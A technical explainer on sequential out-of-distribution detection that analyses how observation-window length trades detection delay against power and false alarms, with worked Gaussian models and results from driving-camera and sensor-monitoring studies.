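# How the observation window trades detection delay against accuracy in sequential out-of-distribution detection

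## What a sequential detector does and how it is judged

A machine-learning model is reliable only on inputs that resemble its training data. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). A sequential OOD detector checks a deployed model's inputs as they arrive and raises an alarm when the stream no longer resembles the training data. Engineers judge the detector by how soon it raises an alarm after a change and how often it raises one when nothing has changed, and improving one usually worsens the other.

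A car's camera might send 20 frames a second to a model trained only on clear weather. Drizzle starts and thickens into a downpour. A detector that alarms at the first wet frame will also alarm at every splash from a passing lorry. One that waits for five seconds of downpour has 100 frames of evidence, but at 50 km/h the car has travelled about 70 metres while using unreliable outputs. The best time to sound the alarm depends on how fast evidence builds up and how much harm a late alarm would do.

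### From input to response

The detector computes a score from each input frame, and the score is higher the less the frame resembles the training data. Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, trained a network to recognise how a clip had been altered (reversed, shuffled, sped up) and used its error as the score, because the error tends to grow on clips unlike the training data. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, used the distance between where a model predicted that nearby road users would go and where they went, rather than a score computed from images. This score adds its own delay, because the full error of a forecast can't be computed until the forecast period is over.

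The detector then collects the scores of the last *w* observations, the window, and combines them into one statistic, such as their mean. Some detectors, such as CUSUM, keep a running sum instead of a window. The detector compares the statistic with an alarm threshold, and each comparison is called a look. If the statistic crosses the threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the car responds by slowing down or handing control to the driver. Guo and Su reset their statistic to zero after an alarm and resume at the next time step, so one drive can produce several alarms.

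Suppose clear frames score 0.2 and downpour frames 1.0, the window holds 16 frames, and the threshold on the mean is 0.5. A splash that raises one frame's score to 1.0 lifts the mean only to 0.25, so the detector raises no alarm. If a downpour starts all at once, the mean reaches 0.5 on the sixth wet frame.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate this with a simulated stream of noise with standard deviation 1. Its mean rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a shift too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2 on the CUSUM statistic, the alarm came 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have caught the change much sooner, but it would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

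### One input, one window, one stream

Much work on OOD detection classifies isolated inputs. A picture comes in, the detector returns a label, and time plays no part.

Labelling a complete window can expose faults that no single frame contains. Each frame from a frozen camera looks ordinary, and only the repetition reveals the fault. Kaur and colleagues use this case, along with skidding cars, to show why the order of frames matters. Their detector takes *w* consecutive observations and returns one label for the whole window.

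A stream can become OOD at any moment, or never. The unknown moment when it does is called the change point. The detector checks the stream repeatedly until the statistic crosses the threshold. Guo and Su (2026) argue in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* that single-frame detectors accumulate no evidence over time and provide no rule for when to stop and declare a change. They also argue that in traffic, small errors on individual frames can add up as vehicles interact.

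### The conformal p-value

A score of 0.7 means little until one knows what scores ordinary data produce. The conformal p-value supplies that comparison. It is the share of held-out in-distribution scores at least as extreme as the new one. For *n* held-out scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a new score $s$,

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n + 1}.$$

The added 1 counts the new score itself. If one of 19 held-out scores is 0.7 or higher, a new score of 0.7 gets p = 2/20 = 0.10. If none is that high, p = 1/20 = 0.05, the lowest value possible with 19 scores. A high score gives a low p-value, so the detector raises an alarm when p falls below a chosen level ε. If the new input and the held-out ones are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance of a false alarm on that input is at most ε, whichever scoring method the designer chose.

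Overlapping video windows violate the independence condition, since two 16-frame windows that start one frame apart share 15 frames. Kaur and colleagues therefore took one randomly placed window from each held-out drive. In their weather experiment, that left 13 windows in each held-out set, so no single p-value could fall below 1/14, or about 0.07. For each new window, they combined 20 p-values, each computed after a randomly chosen alteration of the clip, because an OOD window may look ordinary under one alteration but is less likely to under many. Their guarantee covers only one window at a time. Extending it to a sequence would require a fresh held-out set for every input, which they consider too slow for real-time use, so they reuse the same sets.

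### False alarms, power and delay

The per-look false-alarm rate, α, is the probability that one look raises an alarm on in-distribution data. The average run length to false alarm, γ, is the mean number of looks before a false alarm when the distribution doesn't change. If looks are independent, γ = 1/α. An α of 0.05, a common setting in OOD benchmarks, then gives a false alarm every 20 looks on average, or one per second for the driving camera. Overlapping windows make false alarms cluster, so the real interval is longer, but even this rough estimate shows why a rate that is tolerable for sorting pictures can be useless on a stream.

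Detectors with the same average run length to false alarm, γ, can differ widely in their chance of an early false alarm. Suppose γ is 72,000 looks, or one hour of driving. If false alarms come at a constant rate, the chance of one in the first ten minutes is about 15 per cent. For a detector that alarms at once in half of all drives and after two hours in the other half, γ is the same but the chance is 50 per cent. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues, 2021) therefore bounds the probability of a false alarm within any stretch of given length. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) accepts the average run length for observations that are independent and identically distributed, which consecutive camera frames are not.

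Power is the probability of an alarm when the data are OOD, and it can be interpreted only if the time span is given. A detector with power 0.4 at a single look has power 0.994 over ten independent looks, but its power stays at 0.4 if all ten looks succeed or fail together.

Detection delay is the time from the change point to the first alarm after it. The simplest summary is the mean delay over test runs, but this depends on where the changes fall. For example, a detector that ignores its input and always raises an alarm at look 1,000 has a run length of 1,000. Its delay is zero if the change occurs at look 1,000 and 999 if it occurs at look 1. No practical rule is best for every change point, so theorists usually minimise the worst-case delay while keeping γ above a chosen level.

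They differ over how bad the worst case should be. Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, works with the average delay given that no alarm came before the change; the worst case is then the change point at which this average is largest. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, introduced a stricter measure, which also takes the least favourable observations before the change. With τ for the look at which the alarm comes and ν for the change point, Xie and colleagues write it as

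$$\sup_{\nu \ge 1}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(\tau - \nu)^+ \mid X_1, \dots, X_{\nu-1}\big].$$

The expectation is the mean delay after one particular history $X_1, \dots, X_{\nu-1}$, with alarms before the change counted as zero delay. The inner "ess sup" takes the worst case over histories, ignoring those of probability zero, and the outer "sup" takes the worst case over change points. In the 16-frame example, unusually clean frames scoring 0 just before the downpour would lower the mean score and delay the alarm from the sixth wet frame to the eighth.

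Xie and colleagues call Lorden's measure pessimistic, and for weather it probably is, since when rain starts does not depend on the detector's state. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) points out that the measure suits problems in which whatever causes the change reacts to the observations so far. An attacker who watches the same sensors could do that. Published delays are not always directly comparable, because Lorden counted an alarm at the change point itself as a delay of 1, as do Guo and Su (2025), while Xie and colleagues count it as 0.

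### Runs in which no alarm comes

A run without an alarm has no detection delay to include in the mean, and leaving such runs out favors a detector that misses changes. In an invented example, two detectors process the same ten recordings, each of which continues for 200 frames (ten seconds) after the change. Detector A raises an alarm in all ten, after 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 32, 34, 36, 38 and 40 frames. Detector B raises an alarm in four, after 4, 6, 8 and 10 frames, and raises none in the other six.

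| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean delay, runs with an alarm only | 30 frames | 7 frames |
| Mean delay, silent runs counted as 200 frames | 30 frames | 122.8 frames |
| Alarms within 20 frames (1 second) | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Alarms within 40 frames (2 seconds) | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

In the first row, B appears four times as fast. Counting each run without an alarm as a delay equal to the full length of the recording corrects the ranking, but 122.8 is only a lower bound that would rise with longer recordings. Power within a stated time avoids this problem. It also shows that B is the better detector if harm follows within one second, despite its six misses, which neither average reveals.

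Published delays need the same care. Kaur and colleagues tested several detectors on simulated drives into bad weather. (They treat in-distribution data as the positive class, so their "true negative rate" is the power.) One detector, built on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, had zero power on snow, and its delay there is listed as "NA". A variant of it had a power of 2.75 per cent on fog and a mean delay of 19.65 windows. Random alarms at the 5 per cent false-alarm rate used for the delays would give a similar mean delay of 19 windows, if they were independent from one window to the next.

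### Why AUROC leaves out timing

Many OOD papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD score exceeds a randomly chosen in-distribution one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Researchers compute it by pooling the scores from all frames, so the order of the frames does not affect the result.

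Suppose 100 frames follow the change, of which 80 score above every clear frame and 20 score below every clear frame. The AUROC is 0.80 regardless of the order in which these frames arrive. But a detector that checks single frames can alarm immediately if the 20 low scores come last, and alarms one second late if they come first. The low scores tend to come first when rain thickens, because the earliest wet frames look most like dry ones. AUROC also averages over all possible thresholds, whereas a detector on the road uses only one.

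In the results of Kaur and colleagues, a detector with a higher AUROC sometimes had a longer delay. On night driving, the autoencoder detector had an AUROC of 50.86 per cent, barely better than guessing, and a mean delay of 72.8 windows. A detector based on the apparent motion between frames had an AUROC of 75.07 per cent but a mean delay of 85.4 windows. On snow, the detector with the highest AUROC, 97.52 per cent, was the only one of the three good detectors with any delay, and its delay was just a third of a window.

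### Abrupt, gradual and short-lived changes

Classical theory assumes an abrupt change, with the data following one distribution up to the change point and another from then on. Experimenters like abrupt changes because they know exactly when to start measuring the delay. Guo and Su altered recorded vehicle trajectories from a preset moment, within the limits of what a vehicle can physically do, to avoid the ambiguity of natural drift. Their delays are well defined, but for a kind of change that weather seldom produces.

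When a change is gradual, the change point is partly a convention. Kaur and colleagues used software to add rain, fog, snow or darkness to 27 clear-day drives at slowly rising intensity, and measured the delay from the first window labelled OOD. Suppose rain builds up evenly over 200 frames, at 20 frames per second, and the alarm comes at frame 110. The delay is 4.5 seconds if the change point is set at a tenth of full intensity (frame 20), but only half a second if it is set at half intensity (frame 100).

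A short-lived change may end before enough evidence has built up to raise an alarm. Tartakovsky and colleagues simulated a shift of two standard deviations that lasted a random time, and counted a detection only if the alarm came before the shift ended. They held the probability of a false alarm within any 20 observations to 0.001. Even the optimal rule detected only 37 per cent of shifts when they lasted 5 observations on average, 61 per cent when they averaged 10, and 78 per cent when they averaged 20.

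Average delay is a poor measure for such cases because, as *Quickest Search for a Change Point* (2018) points out, minimising it still permits arbitrarily long delays in individual runs. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) drops this measure and instead counts an alarm as a success if it comes within a set number of observations after the change begins. Earlier alarms within that limit earn no extra credit, and any alarm outside it is a miss for that change. The criterion also suits a lasting change with a deadline after which an alarm comes too late to prevent harm. When only the first observation after the change counts, the optimal rule uses only the current observation. When more observations count, the rule that is optimal on average combines evidence from exactly that many recent ones. The proof assumes independent observations and known distributions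 before and after the change, and neither assumption holds for a driving camera.

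## How window length changes power and delay

A longer window averages out more noise, so the designer can lower the threshold on the mean score without causing more false alarms per look. It also keeps pre-change scores in the average for longer, which can delay the alarm. We can quantify both effects with a simple model in which in-distribution scores are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At the change point, the mean jumps to δ and stays there, while the standard deviation remains 1. With δ = 1, the average OOD score exceeds only 84 per cent of in-distribution scores, so a single score is weak evidence of a change.

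The detector averages the last *w* scores. An average of *w* independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√w, so multiplying it by √w gives a standardised mean, Z, whose standard deviation is 1 at every window length. The detector raises an alarm when Z exceeds a threshold *z*, so the per-look false-alarm rate is α = 1 − Φ(z), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For α = 0.001, z is 3.09. The equivalent threshold on the unscaled average is z/√w, which is 1.38 for a window of 5 and 0.49 for a window of 40.

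The moving average is a natural choice for detecting a shift in a Gaussian mean. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) explains that, for such a shift, the best CUSUM restricted to the last *w* observations is equivalent to comparing their sum with a threshold.

### Power on a fully changed window

Once *w* samples have arrived after the change, every score in the window has mean δ, and Z has mean δ√w. The power at that look is

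$$1 - \Phi\left(z - \delta\sqrt{w}\right).$$

At α = 0.001 and δ = 1, the power is about 0.20 for a window of 5 samples, 0.53 for 10, 0.92 for 20 and 0.999 for 40. Going from 10 to 20 samples adds far more power than going from 20 to 40.

Solving for *w* gives the shortest window with a required power P:

$$w \ge \left(\frac{z + z_P}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where z_P is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability P. It is 0 for a power of 50 per cent, 1.28 for 90 per cent and 2.33 for 99 per cent. At δ = 1 the shortest windows are therefore 10, 20 and 30 samples. Halving δ roughly quadruples them, to 39, 77 and 118. A stricter false-alarm rate costs much less. Cutting α tenfold, to 0.0001, raises z only to 3.72, and the window for 90 per cent power grows from 20 samples to about 25.

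The fall in the per-sample threshold helps detect sensor attacks. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, studied a chemical reactor with three sensors. Their score is the squared gap between predicted and measured values, scaled so that its mean is 3 in normal operation. At a per-look false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the threshold on the sum of scores is 7.81 for a window of 1, 21.03 for 4 and 179.58 for 50. Divided by window length, these thresholds are 7.81, 5.26 and 3.59 per sample. An attacker who holds every score just below the per-sample threshold raises no alarm, so a longer window limits the attacker to smaller persistent falsifications.

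### Delay while the window fills

A sliding window can trigger an alarm before it is full of changed data. After *k* changed samples, with *k* no larger than *w*, the window holds *k* scores with mean δ and w − k scores with mean 0. The mean of Z is then

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = \frac{k\delta}{\sqrt{w}}.$$

The expected window mean rises linearly as changed samples fill the window, and it reaches the threshold after k = z√w/δ of them. This holds only if k ≤ w, which requires w ≥ z²/δ². With z = 3.09 and δ = 1, the shortest such window is 10 samples, and its expected mean reaches the threshold just as the window fills. A window of 40 needs 20 changed samples, and a window of 160 needs 40. The added delay grows with √w, so quadrupling the window doubles it.

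At the crossing, the chance of an alarm at that look is only 50 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance at a single look, *k* must reach (z + 1.28)√w/δ. At δ = 1, a window of 20 needs the fewest samples, all 20 that it holds, while a window of 40 needs 28. In this model, the shortest window that can reach a required power at one look also reaches it soonest.

Windows shorter than z²/δ² can still produce alarms, but only when noise pushes Z upwards. With a window of 5 and δ = 1, the mean of Z never exceeds 2.24, and each look has a 20 per cent chance of an alarm. Looks five samples apart share no data, and four of them fit into the first 20 changed samples, so the chance of an alarm by then is at least 58 per cent, compared with at least 92 per cent for a window of 20. With a window of 1, the chance per look is 1.8 per cent and the mean wait is 55 samples. A short window will eventually catch a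 lasting change, but the wait varies widely between runs.

Holding α fixed puts long windows at some disadvantage, because their overlapping looks produce fewer separate false alarms. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (Noonan, 2021) reports simulated average run lengths, at z = 3, of 1,550 looks for a window of 10 and 5,085 for a window of 50. Lowering the longer window's threshold to about 2.54 would give the two windows similar run lengths. At δ = 1, the longer window's mean would then cross the threshold after 18 samples instead of 22, which is still well above the 10 samples the shorter window needs.

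Information theory gives a length similar to z²/δ², also proportional to 1/δ². The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the average evidence for the change in one changed sample, and for a Gaussian mean shift it equals δ²/2. Tajer and Heydari divide the logarithm of the required average run length, γ, by this divergence to find how long the evidence takes to build up. The theoretical lower bound on delay depends on the same ratio, which for γ = 1,000 is about 14 samples at δ = 1 and 55 at δ = 0.5. Tajer and Heydari prove that a finite-memory rule with a constant threshold becomes optimal, even in the worst case, as the time allowed for detection grows beyond this scale.

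All of these delays assume a look after every sample. Some monitors collect a complete new window before each look, which takes longer. With separate blocks of 20 samples, the first block containing only changed data ends 20 to 39 samples after the change begins. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) counts both the time to fill a window and the time to process it as parts of the delay. In its tests on three image classifiers, larger windows usually improved detection, but the gain varied considerably with the model, the detection method and the shift, so a designer cannot determine the required length from the formula alone.

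### Large and small changes need different windows

Halving δ quadruples both the window needed for a given power and the shortest crossing time of the mean. The following table compares δ = 1 with δ = 0.5 at α = 0.001, where the crossing time is the number of changed samples after which the mean of Z reaches 3.09.

| Window | Power per look, δ = 1 | Crossing time, δ = 1 | Power per look, δ = 0.5 | Crossing time, δ = 0.5 |
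|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | never | 0.02 | never |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10 | 0.07 | never |
| 20 | 0.92 | 14 | 0.20 | never |
| 40 | 0.999 | 20 | 0.53 | 40 |
| 80 | above 0.999 | 28 | 0.92 | 56 |
| 160 | above 0.999 | 40 | 0.999 | 79 |

The window with the quickest crossing at δ = 1 has only a 7 per cent chance per look of detecting the smaller shift. A window of 40 suits the smaller shift but doubles the crossing time for the larger one. At 20 frames a second, this adds half a second of driving on unreliable outputs. A window of 20 is a compromise that detects the larger shift reliably but can miss the smaller one.

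Yang, Eckley and Fearnhead (2024), in *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks*, found the same pattern in simulations of 100 sensors. Longer windows gave more power to detect small shifts but slightly delayed the detection of large ones. In their system, each sensor reports to a central computer only when its moving sum is high, which reduces communication but misses some small changes. Lengthening the window recovered much of the lost power but required more storage.

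Choosing a window is much the same as guessing the size of the change. In *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics*, Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021) note that online methods for detecting a change in mean often need either a window length or an expected size of change. Their algorithm avoids this choice because it is equivalent to running every window length at once.

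### Events shorter than the window

The calculations so far assume that the change lasts. A camera may instead lose a clear view for less than a second as the car passes under a bridge. If such an event lasts ℓ samples and the window is longer than that, the window never contains more than ℓ changed scores. The mean of Z rises to ℓδ/√w and no further, so each additional old sample in the window dilutes the signal. The mean can reach the threshold only if

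$$w \le \left(\frac{\ell\delta}{z}\right)^2.$$

For an event of 15 samples with δ = 1, the upper limit on window length is 23 samples, and the earlier condition, w ≥ z²/δ², sets a minimum of 10. At the best-placed single look, the power is 0.53 for a window of 10, 0.78 for 15, 0.51 for 23, 0.24 for 40 and 0.06 for 100. A window of 100 would almost always detect a lasting shift of this size, but it will probably miss the event. An event shorter than z²/δ² cannot lift the mean to the threshold with any window. At δ = 0.5, this applies to events shorter than 39 samples, or about two seconds of video.

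Power at a single look is highest when the window is exactly as long as the event, and Noonan found the same when counting all the looks around an event. He compared moving sums of different lengths on events of 10 samples at δ = 1 and of 20 samples at δ = 0.5, with an average run length to false alarm of 500, and in both cases power peaked when the window matched the event. At that length the moving sum also beat CUSUM and a more general test that searches over a range of event lengths. The general test did better when the window was poorly matched, and Noonan recommends it unless the designer can guess the duration closely. However, CUSUM and the general test both require the size of the shift in advance, while the moving sum does not. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) also notes that the moving-window test seems sensitive to a mismatch between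 window and event.

When event durations vary, the shortest events limit the window length. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) gives a lower bound on the probability of detection for windows no longer than the shortest possible change. With a longer window, the shorter changes determine the worst case, because the sum over the window mixes changed and unchanged samples. Lengthening the window to gain power against longer events may therefore make half-second events harder to detect.

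A large shift can still be detected when the window also includes unshifted data. Noonan also applied the moving sum to pressure tests on offshore drilling equipment, in which operators raise the pressure and hold it to check for leaks. In one recording, a window of 150 time units located all three tests, although the holds typically last only 50 to 100.

A single-sample spike must be at least z√w standard deviations high to lift the window's mean to the threshold. That is 9.8 standard deviations for a window of 10 and 19.5 for a window of 40. In *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025) argue that a long window would make their test slow to react and raise its threshold, so it would miss some sharp attacks that harm a control system immediately. Their theoretical guarantees use a window of two samples, although most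 of their experiments use 20.

A long window can also merge two events into one. According to *Multiscale change point detection via gradual bandwidth adjustment in moving sum processes* (2021), a detector can misplace or miss successive changes when its window overlaps them. Such merging can also make a detector look better in tests. The detector in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) looks for 10- to 30-second periods when power demand at data centres rises and falls in step. AUROC rose steadily as the window grew from 10 to 50 seconds, but the same window defined the reference episodes, and at 50 seconds neighbouring episodes had merged until only two remained. Two episodes are too few to measure a detection rate or a delay, so the study kept a 30-second window despite its lower AUROC.

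### When neighbouring scores are alike

Consecutive camera frames show nearly the same scene, so their scores tend to be high or low together. A first-order autoregressive model describes this simply: each score's deviation from the mean equals φ times the previous deviation plus fresh noise. Scores *j* samples apart then have correlation φʲ. Adding up these correlations in both directions gives the factor by which the variance of a long average exceeds its value for independent scores:

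$$1 + 2\left(\phi + \phi^2 + \cdots\right) = \frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}.$$

The factor is 3 for φ = 0.5, 7 for φ = 0.75 and 19 for φ = 0.9. At φ = 0.9, every 19 scores in a long window therefore provide about as much evidence as one independent sample. The factor is smaller for short windows because they exclude distant pairs of scores. For a window of 20 at φ = 0.9, the exact factor is 11.1, so the window is equivalent to 1.8 independent samples.

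If the designer ignores the correlation and keeps the threshold at 3.09, a window of 20 samples has a per-look false-alarm rate of about 18 per cent instead of the intended 0.1 per cent. Raising the threshold to restore the intended rate cuts the power at δ = 1 from 0.92 to 0.04. Getting that power back takes a window of roughly 370 samples, or more than 18 seconds of video.

Yang and colleagues measured false positives and detection delay with a window of 100 and a change in all 100 simulated sensors. With no adjustment for correlation, their false-positive figure, for which they give no unit, rose from 0.30 at φ = 0 to 63 at φ = 0.25, 499 at φ = 0.5 and 4,219 at φ = 0.75. Higher thresholds brought the figure back below 1 in the cases they report, but the delay for δ = 1 grew from 46 samples at φ = 0 to 61 at φ = 0.5 and 499 at φ = 0.75. When the change affected only half the sensors and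 φ was 0.75, the listed delay was 5,000 samples, the entire recording after the change.

For strong correlation, they recommend fitting an autoregressive model and monitoring its residuals, the part of each score that the previous score does not predict. The residuals are independent, so the threshold is valid again, but this does not recover the evidence lost to correlation. At φ = 0.9 and δ = 1, the first residual after the change shifts by 2.29 of its own standard deviations. Every later one shifts by only 0.23, because the model predicts most of a lasting shift from the previous score. This is 1/√19 of the original shift of 1, the same loss as before.

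Raising the frame rate helps little for the same reason. If φ is 0.9 at 20 frames a second, keeping every other frame lowers φ to 0.81 and the variance factor to 9.5. A long window of given duration then has half as many frames, but each carries about twice as much information. A window for correlated data is therefore better specified in seconds than in frames.

### What depends on the Gaussian mean-shift model

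Some of these conclusions hold for any distribution. The mean of a partly filled window rises in proportion to its share of changed data, and a short event contributes only its own samples. The exact thresholds and powers depend on the Gaussian assumption, which matters most for short windows at low false-alarm rates. For example, the reactor scores of Tunga and colleagues have a long upper tail. Setting thresholds for such scores from the normal distribution at α = 0.001 would give a true false-alarm rate of about 0.014 for a window of 1, and still about 0.0024 for a window of 50.

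The model also assumes that the in-distribution mean is known, but in practice the designer estimates it from *m* earlier scores. The same estimation error affects every window and raises the variance of Z from 1 to 1 + w/m, averaged over possible sets of earlier scores. With 200 earlier scores, the variance is 1.05 for a window of 10 but 1.5 for a window of 100, so longer windows need a longer record of normal operation. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, a window of 50 needed a threshold of 9.04 with 80 earlier samples and 5.71 with 1,000, for the same target false-alarm rate over the run.

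OOD scores may spread out as well as shift. If their standard deviation doubles while δ stays at 1, the power for a window of 5 rises from 0.20 to about 0.33, and the power for a window of 20 falls from 0.92 to about 0.75. If the standard deviation doubles but the mean does not move, the power is 0.06 per look at every window length. Averaging more scores then does not raise the power, and the detector needs a statistic that responds to the change in spread.

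Each such statistic has its own minimum window length. *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* (2025) compared windows from 5 to 100 samples on a simulated crowd, with five runs at each length. The mean consistently gave the shortest delay. A distance between whole distributions detected the change slowly with windows of 20 samples or fewer and became stable only from about 40, because estimating a distribution's shape takes more data than estimating its mean. The ranking might well differ for a change that didn't affect the mean.

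The preference for windows near z²/δ² depends most of all on the sudden jump. Suppose instead that the mean rises by 0.01 per sample, as when rain thickens. Once the window lies wholly within the rise, its average lags the current mean by about half a window, and the mean of Z reaches the threshold after about

$$k = \frac{z}{0.01\sqrt{w}} + \frac{w}{2}$$

samples. The first term falls as the window grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest for a window of about 46, whose mean crosses after 69 samples. A window of 10, the best length for a sudden jump to δ = 1, takes 103 samples, while one of 160, too long to lie wholly within the rise when it crosses, takes 88. For this slow change, erring on the long side is the cheaper mistake.

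Image classifier experiments in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) agree with this calculation. The method tracks a deployed model's error rate. Smaller windows worked better for abrupt changes and larger ones for gradual changes, but the differences were modest, and the study ultimately used a window of 60 for both.

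## Fixed-window detectors for camera and sensor streams

Camera detectors use scores from neural networks, which rarely follow a Gaussian distribution, so many designers convert each score to a p-value before combining the evidence. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) presents such a detector for a simulated car and tests it with N = 5, 10 and 20 p-values per decision.

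### From score to alarm

The experiments used two networks, a variational autoencoder and deep support vector data description (SVDD). The autoencoder's score is the squared difference between an image and its reconstruction. Deep SVDD maps each image to a point and is trained to place ordinary images close to a fixed centre. Its score is the squared distance from that centre. With either network, the p-value is the share of held-out images (2,040 in the main experiment) that score at least as high as the new frame.

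Their formula leaves out the 1 usually added to the numerator and denominator of a conformal p-value. A frame that scores higher than every held-out image therefore gets a p-value of zero, and the next step divides by a power of that p-value, which is division by zero. Ordinary driving should produce such a frame about once every 2,041 frames, or every 102 seconds at 20 frames a second, so a working detector needs a minimum p-value, such as 1/2,041.

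One low p-value is weak evidence, because about one ordinary frame in 20 has a p-value below 0.05. The detector therefore combines N p-values in a martingale, which works like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Each p-value multiplies the fortune by $c\,p^{c-1}$, where c lies between 0 and 1. For c = 0.5 the factor is 0.5/√p, which is 5 for p = 0.01, 1 for p = 0.25 and 0.5 for p = 1. On in-distribution data all p-values are equally likely, and the factor averages exactly 1. The best c depends on the strength of the change, so the detector averages over all of them:

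$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{N} c\,p_i^{\,c-1}\,dc.$$

Ten p-values of 0.5 give an M of about 0.2, ten of 0.05 give about 2,100, and twenty of 0.05 give about 12 million. Because M grows so fast, Cai and Koutsoukos use its logarithm.

### Two meanings of N

In the SVDD version, the detector combines the p-values of the last N frames, where N is the window length, and raises an alarm when log M exceeds a threshold.

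In the autoencoder version, all N p-values come from a single frame. The encoder produces a range of possible codes for the image, and the detector samples N of them and rebuilds the image from each. A larger N makes the measurement of the current frame steadier but adds no information about earlier frames. That information is carried by a CUSUM, which adds up log M over time.

The two versions also differ in computing time. The autoencoder version rebuilds the image N times, and its median time per frame rose from 18.7 milliseconds at N = 5 to 37.4 at N = 10 and 75.2 at N = 20. The simulated camera delivers a frame every 50 milliseconds, so at N = 20 the detector falls behind, although the paper presents it as a real-time method. The SVDD version processes only the newest frame and reuses the earlier p-values, which takes about 2.2 milliseconds at every N.

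The 2020 paper treated the N p-values from one frame as independent and uniformly distributed. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, corrected this, since all the rebuilt images depend on the same input. The p-values in an SVDD window are not independent either, because consecutive frames look alike. For the SVDD version, Cai and Koutsoukos recommend choosing N from the correlation between scores. In the braking simulation described below, the average correlation fell below 0.1 for frames more than nine apart, so they used a window of 10 in their worked example. This rule makes the window longer than the range of the correlation, but neighbouring frames inside it remain correlated.

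### The braking simulation

In the main experiment, a neural network used camera images to estimate the distance to a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. A controller then braked from a starting speed of 90 to 100 km/h, aiming to stop one to three metres short. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the network and both detectors on rain levels from 0 to 20 on the simulator's 100-point scale. They then ran 200 test episodes at 20 frames a second. The rain level started between 0 and 10 and rose steadily for 60 to 100 frames. It passed 20 in 92 episodes, which they counted as OOD, and stayed below 20 in the other 108. The rain affected the images but not the car's grip. But in one OOD episode, the distance error reached almost 11 metres and the car hit the one in front.

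They set the thresholds by what they call a simple search, aiming for a mean delay below 25 frames. They measured the delay from the frame in which the rain passed 20. Every setting they list detected all 92 OOD episodes.

| | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder: shortest mean delay with no false alarm | 19.84 frames | 18.65 frames | 18.46 frames |
| SVDD: mean delay with one false alarm | 20.85 frames | 14.38 frames | 12.02 frames |
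| SVDD: mean delay with no false alarm | none listed | 17.78 frames | 13.29 frames |

Quadrupling N in the autoencoder version shortened the delay by only 1.4 frames, as expected, since the extra p-values come from the same moment. In the SVDD version, doubling the window from 10 to 20 frames cut the delay achieved without false alarms from 0.89 to 0.66 seconds, a difference of about six metres of travel for a car at 97 km/h.

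The false-alarm counts come from only about 13 minutes of driving (108 in-distribution episodes of about seven seconds each). A detector that averages 14 false alarms an hour would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising none in that time.

### How a longer window can shorten the delay

The 20-frame window gave an earlier alarm here than the 10-frame window, even though it takes longer to fill with OOD frames, because its threshold allows larger p-values. For a given N, M depends only on the product of the p-values, so a threshold on log M is also a threshold on their geometric mean, the Nth root of that product. The detector raises an alarm when the geometric mean falls below about 0.020 with 10 frames and a threshold of 14, and below 0.047 with 20 frames and a threshold of 17.

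The longer window could respond to lighter rain because M multiplies evidence across frames. At a constant p-value of 0.05, going from 10 frames to 20 raises log M from 7.7 to 16.3, while the threshold had to rise only from 14 to 17 to avoid false alarms.

Whether that makes it faster depends on how sudden and how large the change is. The evidence from one frame is −ln p, which averages 1 on in-distribution data. If the evidence climbs by 0.1 per frame as rain thickens, then with the two thresholds above, the 20-frame window raises an alarm after about 30 frames and the 10-frame window after about 34. If the p-values instead drop at once to 0.001, the 10-frame window needs five OOD frames and the 20-frame window needs seven. If they drop at once to only 0.03, the 20-frame window needs 17, and the 10-frame window reaches its threshold only if random variation adds enough evidence.

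The simulated rain increased gradually and was still close to the training range when it passed the OOD mark, both of which favour a long window. The threshold search was also coarse. For the 10-frame window, the listed thresholds jump from 12, with one false alarm, to 14, with none, and the delay rises by 3.4 frames. A threshold of 13 might have avoided the false alarm with less delay than 14. The 2022 article adds a 15-frame window, but it comes from the same simulation. Its delay without false alarms is 15.36 frames, which falls between those of the other two windows.

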